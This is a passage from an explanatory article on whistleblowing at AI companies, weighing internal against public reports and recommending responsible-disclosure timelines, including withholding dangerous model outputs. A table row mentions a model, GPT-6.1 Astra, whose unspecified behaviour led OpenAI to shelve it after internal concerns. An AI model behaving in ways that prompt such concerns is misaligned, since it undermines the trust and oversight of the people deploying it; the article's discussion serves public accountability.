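| The race between AI companies, September 2026 | Public resignation | Over 100 million people saw the posts | Yes for attention, unclear for company decisions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, September 2026 | Internal concerns | OpenAI shelved the model | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

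The two clearest successes outside the company both involved something specific that a journalist could check, a prompt in one case and a document in the other. But the table probably makes internal reporting look less effective than it is, because outsiders rarely hear about faults that managers fix internally.

Outside reports have the opposite problem, since the ones nobody noticed are missing. AIWI finds that all six of its named whistleblowers had some effect on their company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and people who attracted none would be unlikely to make the list. The whistleblowers' personal outcomes varied. Three of the six founded organisations, and Jones kept his job. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed, according to AIWI.

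Computer security researchers often report a flaw privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it, commonly 90 days, and then publish. An employee is in a weaker position than an independent researcher because her contract may forbid her to publish anything. She could still set a date for going to a regulator if the company has not acted, and a lawyer can tell her how to do so safely. For the CV gap, a few weeks would be enough for the company to repeat the test and warn its customers. She should tell the authorities sooner about a weapons finding, and she should never publish the model's answers, because they would stay dangerous even after the company had fixed the model.
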